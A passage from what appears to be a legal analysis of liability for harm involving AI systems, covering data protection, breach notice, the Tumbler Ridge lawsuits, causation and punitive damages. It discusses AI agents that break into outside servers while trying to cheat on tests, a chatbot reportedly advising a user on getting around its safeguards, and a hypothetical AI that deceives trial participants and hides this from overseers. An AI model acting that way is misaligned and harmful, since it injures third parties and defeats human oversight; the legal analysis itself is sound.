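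Agents with access to a user's email raise a related problem, because they read messages from people who don't know an agent is involved. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies on behalf of the EU. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents, and have now promised not to. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR. But those companies had chosen to collect the messages, so they are plainly controllers, and the commission is still assessing other issues that agents raise.

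### Who controls what an agent takes unasked?

The employee records in California's complaint are a harder case. Suppose an agent trying to cheat on a test breaks into a haulage company's server and copies its staff list. The company is the controller of the list, but it is unclear whether the developer also becomes a controller, since it never asked for the list and had no use for it.

Regulators have only partly answered who is responsible when an AI agent opens personal records. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as one of the means a controller chooses, and warns that agents may take in data about people whom the controller never meant to include. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law firm's commentary,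 concludes that the processing remains attributable to whoever deploys the agent and determines its purposes. That would include a developer that runs the agent itself. However, the AEPD's guide is for organisations that use agents to handle personal data, and it does not cover the development of language models.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses wording that is better for claimants, saying that organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate". But it also lists the difficulty of working out who is a controller as one of the new risks of agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO did not intend its January 2026 report as formal guidance.

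The most useful precedent is probably *Google Spain* (2014). Google argued that its search engine gathered web pages automatically, without distinguishing personal data from other information. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought that a controller must in some sense be aware that it is handling personal data. The court disagreed and held that Google was a controller because it determined the purposes and means of running the search engine. In 2018 the court also held that a Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes its members made while preaching door to door, even if it had never seen the notes or given written instructions about them.

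A developer can reply that Google wanted the web pages and the religious community encouraged the preaching, whereas nobody wanted the staff list. It might instead compare the agent to a rogue employee. In 2014 an auditor with a grudge against the British supermarket chain Morrisons published payroll data on nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, and the auditor was a controller of the data in his own right. An AI agent cannot be a controller, because a controller has to be a person or an organisation. If a court treated the agent like the auditor, nobody would be the controller of the copied list. The Court of Justice has interpreted "controller" broadly to avoid leaving people unprotected, so it would probably side with the claimants, though the developer's argument is reasonable.

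The legal position is clearer once the developer finds the staff list in its logs. If it keeps the list to investigate the break-in, it has chosen a purpose for the data and can hardly deny being a controller from then on. It needs a lawful reason to keep the list, which could be a pending lawsuit, and must store the list securely and delete it when that reason no longer applies.

If the developer was a controller from the start, it collected the list without a lawful basis, and a regulator could fine it under the GDPR up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator would have to show that the infringement was intentional or negligent, but the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that management need not have known about it. LASST's hacking claim, by contrast, requires proof of what OpenAI's staff knew. A careless developer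 may therefore face more legal risk under the GDPR than under any hacking statute.

The GDPR may not apply to a test in California. It covers processing in the context of a European establishment's activities, and processing by organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. OpenAI has European offices and customers, but a test of an unreleased model isn't obviously connected with either. *Google Spain* helps claimants because the court found a sufficient connection between the American search engine and a Spanish subsidiary that sold its advertising. But that advertising paid for the search engine, while selling ChatGPT subscriptions in Madrid is only loosely connected with a hacking test in San Francisco.

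### Reporting a breach in Europe

A controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The AEPD's *Informe brechas diciembre 2025* counts 89 notifications from organisations that had already told the people affected, 85 from those that planned to and 45 from those that did not. The AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) says that the agency received more than 2,700 notifications in 2025 and that a notification doesn't necessarily lead to proceedings.

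As in Australia, the duty to report falls on the organisation whose systems the intruder entered. The haulage company's 72 hours start only when it learns of the break-in, so a developer that discovers the break-in first can delay the report by not telling anyone. As OpenAI has said, the organisations involved can decide whether to disclose these incidents publicly, but a European organisation has much less choice about telling its regulator.

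Even if the developer is a controller of the copied list, it may not have to report the break-in. The reporting duty covers data for which a controller is already responsible, and the haulage company was responsible for the list when the agent broke in. The argument that the developer became responsible at that same moment seems strained, though a regulator could make it.

The duty to notify fits better. A controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. The developer would then have to write to the employees, which it could do because it now has their addresses. The law makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and the developer would very likely rely on it if it planned to delete the list the next day.

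### Breach notices and damages in the United States

Every American state has a law requiring businesses to tell people about certain data breaches. California passed the first in 2002, and since January 2026 businesses there have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected. The duty falls on the business that owns or licenses the data. A company that maintains data for another must tell the owner immediately. A developer whose agent broke in did not own, license or maintain the data before the break-in, so the haulage company would again have to send the notices.

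American laws also cover far less information than the GDPR. California's notification law covers a name only in combination with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number or medical information. It also covers stolen login details. If the employee records held only names, birth dates and addresses, the law would not require anyone to notify the employees. Washington state's law, by contrast, covers a name with a full date of birth.

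The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents claim between $107 and $799 each per incident, without proving any loss, if their unencrypted data was stolen, or accessed and removed, because a business failed to take reasonable security measures. The claim covers only a short list of sensitive information. If an agent took the names and Social Security numbers of 10,000 Californian employees from a company with poor security, the company could owe between $1.07 million and $7.99 million. The agent's developer would owe nothing under this provision, because the data had not been in its care.

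Data-breach lawsuits usually target the organisation that held the data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a claim that OpenAI and Mixpanel failed to protect users' names, email addresses and other details from hackers. OpenAI is a defendant because it was responsible for its users' data. This focus has made sense because hackers are hard to find and seldom able to pay. That reasoning no longer applies when the hacker is an AI agent belonging to a rich company, but the statutes still direct claims at the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

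California's medical privacy law allows patients to claim $1,000 each from anyone who negligently releases their medical information. In 2014 an appeal court dismissed claims worth up to $4 billion after a thief stole a computer containing more than four million patients' records from the healthcare company Sutter Health. The patients could not say that anyone had looked at the records, and the court held that confidentiality is not breached until "an unauthorized person" views the information. If only an AI agent has read a patient's file, a hospital could argue that no person has viewed it, and might quote the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool. A judge could well reject the argument, because an agent, unlike a stolen computer, can use what it reads.

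### Australia's privacy tort

Since 10 June 2025 Australians have been able to sue directly over a serious invasion of privacy, whether the defendant intruded on their seclusion or misused information about them. Misuse includes collecting information. The claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the public interest in protecting that privacy must outweigh any competing public interest. The claimant does not have to prove damage. Damages for distress and punishment together cannot exceed A$478,550, or the maximum for non-economic loss in defamation cases if that is higher.

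Unlike California's statutes, the tort can apply to the developer as well as the organisation that held the records. But the invasion of privacy must have been intentional or reckless, and staff who carelessly failed to notice even an obvious risk would not be reckless.

Recklessness is still much easier to prove than the knowledge that Australia's hacking offence requires. Suppose a developer's staff learn that agents have twice broken into outside databases, restart the test without fixing the cause and write that they will deal with any complaints later. A court could find the developer reckless, even though nobody was sure the agents would break in again. If the earlier escapes had involved only agents exchanging messages, the developer could argue that its staff expected more messages and never thought about anyone's private records.

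The invasion must also be serious. A court would probably find it serious if an agent had copied psychiatric notes. Copying an employee's name and address will often be too trivial, but not if the employee has moved to escape a violent partner and the agent posts the address online.

### A pumping station with no personal data

Suppose an agent enters the control system for a water company's pumping station. The system contains valve settings and pressure readings, but no information about any person. The agent closes the valves and leaves a town without water for two days. This is far more serious than copying a staff list, but privacy law barely covers it. The agent has handled no personal data under the GDPR, exposed no sensitive records that would require an American breach notice, and invaded no individual's privacy under the Australian tort.

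The severity of the intrusion does not affect whether privacy law applies. The law protects people from misuse of information about them, so it considers severity only after establishing that such information is involved. The Medicare break-in is in the same category, as far as OpenAI could determine in its review.

Almost all computer systems contain some personal data under the EU's broad definition. If the pumping station keeps a log of which engineers signed in, their usernames are probably personal data, and a data protection regulator could ask how well the water company had protected them. It could require better protection for the usernames, but it could not compensate the town for losing its water.

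## Duty and causation when a criminal uses a model

If a criminal used a model to close the pumping station's valves, the criminal would clearly be at fault, and hacking law covers deliberate break-ins. But criminals are often penniless, abroad or dead, so the town would probably ask whether the model's developer has to pay as well. The town would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the harm would not have happened without the model's help. People in a small Canadian town are trying to establish both after a mass shooting.

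### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. The company did not tell the police, and she opened a second account.

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Bereaved families then filed seven suits in a federal court in California, and 30 more claimants, including teachers and students, joined them in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation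 (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September.

The claimants allege that two OpenAI employees reviewed the first account, believed that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious violence, and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia says the company's leaders refused. In its complaint, quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province says, "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so.

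On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. Their two main arguments are that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI had already argued that the cases belong in Canada. The claimants reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

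In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She has not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty or whether a warning would have saved them.

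### Tarasoff and the duty to protect strangers

The common law generally does not require people to protect strangers from one another. Someone who overhears a murder plot in a café may be morally obliged to call the police, but the victim's family cannot sue them for staying silent. The main exceptions are for defendants who helped create the danger and for those with a special relationship to the attacker or the victim.

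California's leading case on relationships with attackers is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her, and two months later he killed her. The state supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they realise, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence.

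Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but judges have also found special relationships outside medicine. In 2018, for example, the same court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class.

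OpenAI has better arguments against a duty than its lack of a licence. The university's duty came from its relationship with the students it had to protect, whereas few, if any, of the Tumbler Ridge claims depend on the victims having used ChatGPT. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that a social website owed no duty to a member who died after buying contaminated heroin from another member, because running an online service does not by itself create a special relationship with its users. That website only carried messages between people, however, while ChatGPT generates its own. California courts have also limited *Tarasoff* to threats against identifiable victims. In 1980 the state supreme court rejected a claim against a county over a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and killed one after the county released him. If the shooter never mentioned the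 school or anyone in it, OpenAI can rely on that case.

A broad duty to report users would also lead to many reports about innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A filter that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would produce about 100,900 reports, fewer than 1 per cent of them about dangerous people. These figures are invented, but any filter for a rare danger has this problem. According to MobileSyrup, OpenAI says its automated systems leave the hardest decisions to people, under standards meant to balance security against privacy.

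The claimants do not need a duty to report everyone whom a filter flags. According to the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, OpenAI's staff had identified the danger and knew whom to call, though she still considers failure to warn a difficult theory. A court could limit the duty to cases in which a trained reviewer has found a credible threat, which would require far fewer reports.

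Privacy law gives OpenAI little excuse for not alerting the authorities. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their users' messages, but it allows, though does not require, them to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death. Corley has also found that OpenAI failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

A duty that depends on what reviewers find creates a problem, because a company that never looks will never acquire it. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about an account its staff had reviewed and closed. *Tarasoff* partly deals with this problem by holding therapists to what they should have realised,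 but courts can judge therapists against a body of professional practice, and no comparable body exists for people who review chatbot accounts.

### What ChatGPT said to the shooter

The claimants don't need a special relationship if ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely. Corley called its responses "a central issue in these cases", noting that the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised a home-made weapon accessory, suggested improvements to it and advised the shooter on getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. No court has yet made findings about these exchanges.

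In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, although the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly, and rejected its free-speech defence in a few lines. If the reports are accurate, ChatGPT's encouragement was more personal than the station's broadcasts.

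Instructions for crime have also fallen outside First Amendment protection. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the publisher of a manual for contract killers could face trial after a reader followed it and murdered three people. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession and forbids violent uses. Its First Amendment argument is weakest against the claim that it should have called the police, because that claim does not restrict what ChatGPT may say.

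Other claimants rely on the chatbot's design. The family of a woman whose son killed her and then himself alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge refused to dismiss or pause that suit, but only because OpenAI had misread a rule about parallel cases in state and federal courts. Before the September filings over Tumbler Ridge, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Most concern ChatGPT.

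### When a later crime breaks the chain

Even a careless defendant can sometimes escape liability when someone else's crime comes between the carelessness and the harm. In 1907 a railway tank car derailed in Louisville, Kentucky, and petrol ran into the street. A bystander struck a match and caused an explosion. The state's highest court held that the railway would be liable if the man had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had set fire to the petrol on purpose. Lawyers call such an intervening crime a superseding cause, because it replaces the original carelessness as the legal cause of the harm.

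Modern courts apply the rule less strictly. If the risk of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not break the chain of causation. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability by arguing that the stranger committed the theft. The duty in *Tarasoff* depends on this principle, because the danger a therapist must guard against is always a patient's violent act.

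This modern rule suits frontier systems well. Developers test their models for help with hacking and biological weapons because they expect some people to want that help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. A developer whose framework discusses biological weapons can hardly claim that a terrorist's use of its model was unforeseeable. It can still argue that it took reasonable precautions, or that the terrorist would have succeeded without the model.

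Suing a developer for aiding the crime is much less promising. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The companies knew the group used their services, but they treated it like any other user and did not consciously take part in the attack.

### Would a warning have worked?

The Tumbler Ridge claimants have to prove that a telephone call would probably have prevented the shooting. Proving that a call "could" have prevented it, the word British Columbia used in its complaint, is not enough. The police would have had to take the report seriously and find lawful grounds to act, perhaps by removing guns or arranging treatment. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a call but released Poddar. Any police action would also have had to remain effective for about eight months, from the ban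 until the attack in February.

OpenAI says that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, with police officers, doctors and school officials whom a California court cannot order to testify (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). This evidence would help the claimants if it showed that the police had acted on earlier warnings, and would help OpenAI if it showed that the police had ignored them.

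A claim that OpenAI should have made a call would fail if the jury thought the call had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the attack. California courts do not usually compensate people for losing a less-than-even chance. In 1991 an appeal court applied this rule to a patient whose doctor had diagnosed lung cancer late.

### How much of the risk came from the model

Hacking and biological weapons raise the same question about the model's help. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a criminal's attempt succeeds without the model and *p*₁ the chance with it. If the attempt succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is

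(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If 1,000 similar criminals use a model that raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, 30 succeed instead of 10, so 20 of the 30 (67 per cent) owe their success to the model. If the model instead raises their chance from 10 to 15 per cent, 150 succeed instead of 100, and only a third of the 150 owe their success to it. A civil claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so only victims in the first case can win.

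| Chance without the model | Chance with it | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Successes due to the model | Share | Successes the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 30 | 20 | 67% | 30 |
| 10% | 15% | 150 | 50 | 33% | 0 |

In both cases the developer pays the wrong amount, even if every victim sues and proves carelessness. It pays for ten crimes too many in the first case and 50 too few in the second, although the second model does more harm. Courts could instead make it pay each victim in proportion to the model's share of the risk. They have done something similar when a patient could not identify a drug's manufacturer, but not as a general rule.

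American judges already use this reasoning in cases about toxic substances. When families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, the Ninth Circuit held in 1995 that their statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The share exceeds one half exactly when *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀.

The formula assumes that the model never turns a success into a failure, and that the criminal would have tried anyway. If a chatbot persuades someone to attempt a crime they would never have considered, *p*₀ is zero for that person and the share is 100 per cent. The result also depends on what "without the model" means, because a developer may argue that its model made no difference when the criminal would have used a competitor's instead. If every developer could argue this, none would pay damages, and judges would probably resist excusing one careless company because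 another would have been just as careless.

### Evidence from a laboratory and a simulated network

The best experiment on beginners in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong and colleagues (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the set, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

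Taken literally, those figures imply that the model's share of the risk was negative. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The central estimate implies a share of 29 per cent, and the top of the range implies 62 per cent. A claimant relying on this trial would therefore probably lose, but a developer could not use it to prove its model harmless.

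The trial is also out of date for anyone suing over a current model. Its results don't cover people with scientific training, and completing laboratory tasks falls far short of carrying out an attack. A claimant would want a new study of the model in question, with participants as skilled as the actual criminal, and few victims could afford one.

The evidence on hacking supports the opposite conclusion. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised the network unaided in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

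The institute's test is not enough for a claimant to show that *p*₀ is close to zero and *p*₁ close to one. It compared one model with another, not a person with and without a model. The institute also switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do and of what OpenAI should now foresee, but not of how likely a particular gang was to break into a particular hospital.

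How much a model contributes to a crime depends heavily on who the criminal is. A military hacking unit might succeed 60 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with a model, so the model accounts for 25 per cent of its successes with the model. For a teenager whose success rate rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the figure is 99 per cent. Developers are therefore most exposed to claims over crimes by amateurs, even though experts may do more damage.

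Neither study can prove that the criminal used the model. A claimant needs records of the actual crime for that, and good records can make the statistics almost unnecessary. If a jury can see from logs that a gang failed to break in for six months, then asked a model for help and succeeded the same afternoon, it does not need a randomized trial to conclude that the model helped. The developer usually holds those logs, so the victim needs some reason to suspect the developer's model before seeking them.

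### Who pays for an AI-assisted hack?

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026), so the thieves are unlikely to pay damages. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the tool was Binance's own and the other steps needed no AI.

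If Segal is right, anyone who lost money has a more natural claim against Binance, which chose what its tool could reach, than against the developer of whatever model the tool used. A skilled state team had a good chance of success without the model. The case would be different if the thieves had used a public chatbot to find a flaw that no human had noticed.

Porcaro would let victims recover everything from the company hosting the model, while the Cato Institute would have the law concentrate on the criminal and ignore the tool. Existing rules on shared responsibility produce something like both results, depending on the state. Suppose a hacker destroys $20 million of a hospital's equipment and cannot be found, and a jury assigns 90 per cent of the responsibility to the hacker and 10 per cent to a careless developer. In California, each is liable for the whole economic loss, so the developer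 pays $20 million. In a state that has abolished joint liability, the developer pays $2 million and the hospital bears the rest.

The first result seems harsh on the developer and the second on the hospital, which may have done nothing wrong. Joint liability is easier to defend when the hacker could not have succeeded without the model than when the model merely saved the hacker some time. In the latter case, though, the hospital should usually fail to prove causation. Neither rule usually helps a stranger whose loss is purely financial.

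### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone can then run a copy privately, and a skilled user can often remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what people do with these copies or take them back.

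*Tarasoff* is almost useless against a developer that publishes its model's weights. The developer has no conversations to review and nobody to report, so a court can examine only the decision to publish. The claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested the model more thoroughly, removed a dangerous ability or kept the weights private. Terms of use that forbid crime may bind the people who download the model, but they can't take away a stranger's right to sue.

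Two California cases from the 1950s suggest how a judge might approach the decision. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a motorist left her key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured a motorcyclist. The state supreme court held that she had no duty to protect other road users from the thief's driving. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), workmen left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some drunken young men started it but could not stop it, and it crashed through a house. The same court held that the owners did have a duty to prevent this, because an unattended bulldozer attracts people who cannot control it and can do far more damage than a car.

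An ordinary language model is more like the car, since it helps a criminal about as much as many everyday tools do. A model that can break into a defended network without help is more like the bulldozer. But the bulldozer's owners gained nothing by leaving it unlocked, while open models let researchers study AI, let hospitals keep patients' records on their own machines and let small companies avoid depending on a few large ones. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against the danger, just as it weighs the burden of any other precaution.

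Causation is also harder to prove when the model is open. If a criminal deletes their copy, there may be no log of how they used it. Someone else may have altered the model after its release, perhaps to remove its safeguards, and the developer could argue that the alteration was a superseding cause. That argument should fail if the developer knew before release that people would alter the model this way. But the claimant would still have to identify the original model, and might never collect damages if the developer is in China, as many publishers of open models are.

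An open release also affects claims against other defendants. Once criminals can freely download a model that raises their chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent, a later developer whose model raises it to 15 per cent can argue that the baseline should be 10. On that baseline, its model accounts for 33 per cent of the chance of success instead of 93. If the first developer is out of reach and the second wins on causation, the victim recovers nothing, although the two models together made the crime 15 times as likely to succeed.

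## Damages when loss of control could cause unpayable harm

A large developer can pay a hospital $20 million in damages, but if an AI system did enormous damage and nobody could switch it off, the cost could exceed everything its developer owns. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who would treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. To make liability work against such a catastrophe, Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the danger, the developer should be charged for the catastrophe it risked.

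### More than a company can lose

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. If removing the risk would cost $2 billion, the developer would save money by leaving it in place. Its incentive to remove the risk is probably even weaker than this suggests, because much of an AI company's market value consists of profits that investors expect later, and a catastrophe could wipe those out before any victim reached court.

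Strict liability does not solve this problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that might do $200 billion of damage, and a choice of three safety programmes. The table gives two totals for each programme. The first adds the programme's cost to the expected damages that a strictly liable developer could pay, and the second adds it to the full expected harm to society.

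| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a significant reason to do more, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. On these figures, that reason would be enough if courts required the advanced programme, which would cost the developer $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic one. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to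 be careless and risk bankruptcy.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warned of the same limit in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the American research organisation RAND. They found that developers who skip leading safety practices face considerable liability, perhaps enough to bankrupt them, and costly lawsuits in many states at once. They suggested that legislators could clarify liability or set minimum safety requirements for especially risky development.

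In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil points out that human extinction would leave nobody alive to bring a claim and that a lesser disaster might leave no working courts. Existing law also has trouble valuing the loss, because in almost every American state a wrongful death claim compensates survivors for what they have lost, not the dead person for losing their life. Taken literally, the rule would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doesn't expect judges to be that literal, but would like statutes to count the value of a life to the person who lost it.

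### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, usually because its conduct was outrageous. Weil would use them to make defendants pay for the part of the expected harm that compensation doesn't cover.

In the $10 trillion example, the developer expects to pay $1 billion, which leaves $9 billion of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose the same flaw has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. A court could order an extra $90 billion after that accident, because a 1-in-10 chance of paying $90 billion has an expected cost of $9 billion. If the catastrophe would leave no courts, the developer expects to pay nothing for it, and the extra award would have to be $100 billion.

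These awards are huge, but a company worth $1 trillion could probably raise the money. If the smaller accident had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the award would have to be $9 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. In this example, the method fails if the chance of a smaller accident is below about 0.9 per cent, because the award would then exceed the company's value.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each an extra $20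 million.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one claimant's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *C*ₚ is the claimant's compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction compares two elasticities, which measure how far precautions that reduce an injury also reduce catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. *E*ₐ is the average for all the compensable injuries. Weil includes this fraction so that developers can't avoid these damages by preventing only the small accidents that would get them sued.

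Weil suggests that a court could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm the system actually did. That would make the award too small whenever the accident was not certain to happen. If an accident with a 1-in-10 chance does $100 million of damage, the developer should have expected $10 million of harm. Using $10 million as *C*ₜ, the formula gives the necessary $90 billion, assuming the elasticities are equal. If the court uses $100 million instead, the award is only $9 billion, and the developer's expected payment covers only a tenth of the shortfall.

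### What a jury would have to estimate

The jury's hardest task would be to estimate *N* as a reasonable developer should have estimated it before releasing the model. Weil proposes using safety tests to list the ways the model might cause a catastrophe. For each one, experts would estimate whether the model is capable of it, how likely a capable model would be to do it, and how much harm would follow. The sum would be a minimum, since the tests would miss some dangers. The jury would also need the elasticities, which nobody knows how to measure well.

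Expert witnesses would disagree widely about the risk. If one put the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first figure would imply a $90 billion award and the second $900 million. Weil replies that juries can make mistakes as long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Regulators also have to estimate the risk, and they must do so before they can learn anything about the system from a failure.

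When two experts disagree about the probability of an unpayable harm, their disagreement can affect whether an expensive rule is justified, but a cheap precaution is worthwhile at either figure. A punitive award, however, changes in direct proportion to the probability the jury chooses. It is also hard to know whether juries' estimates are right on average when the event has never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the awards would send developers "a very oblique and noisy signal", and doubts that they would make developers take more care.

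### The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a car as new without telling the buyer it had been repainted. Repainting had reduced the car's value by $4,000. The court found the $2 million punitive award grossly excessive, given how blameworthy BMW was, the ratio between the award and the harm, and the statutory penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

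The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion that Weil wants the developer to pay. A $90 billion award at that ratio would require the smaller accident to cause $10 billion of harm.

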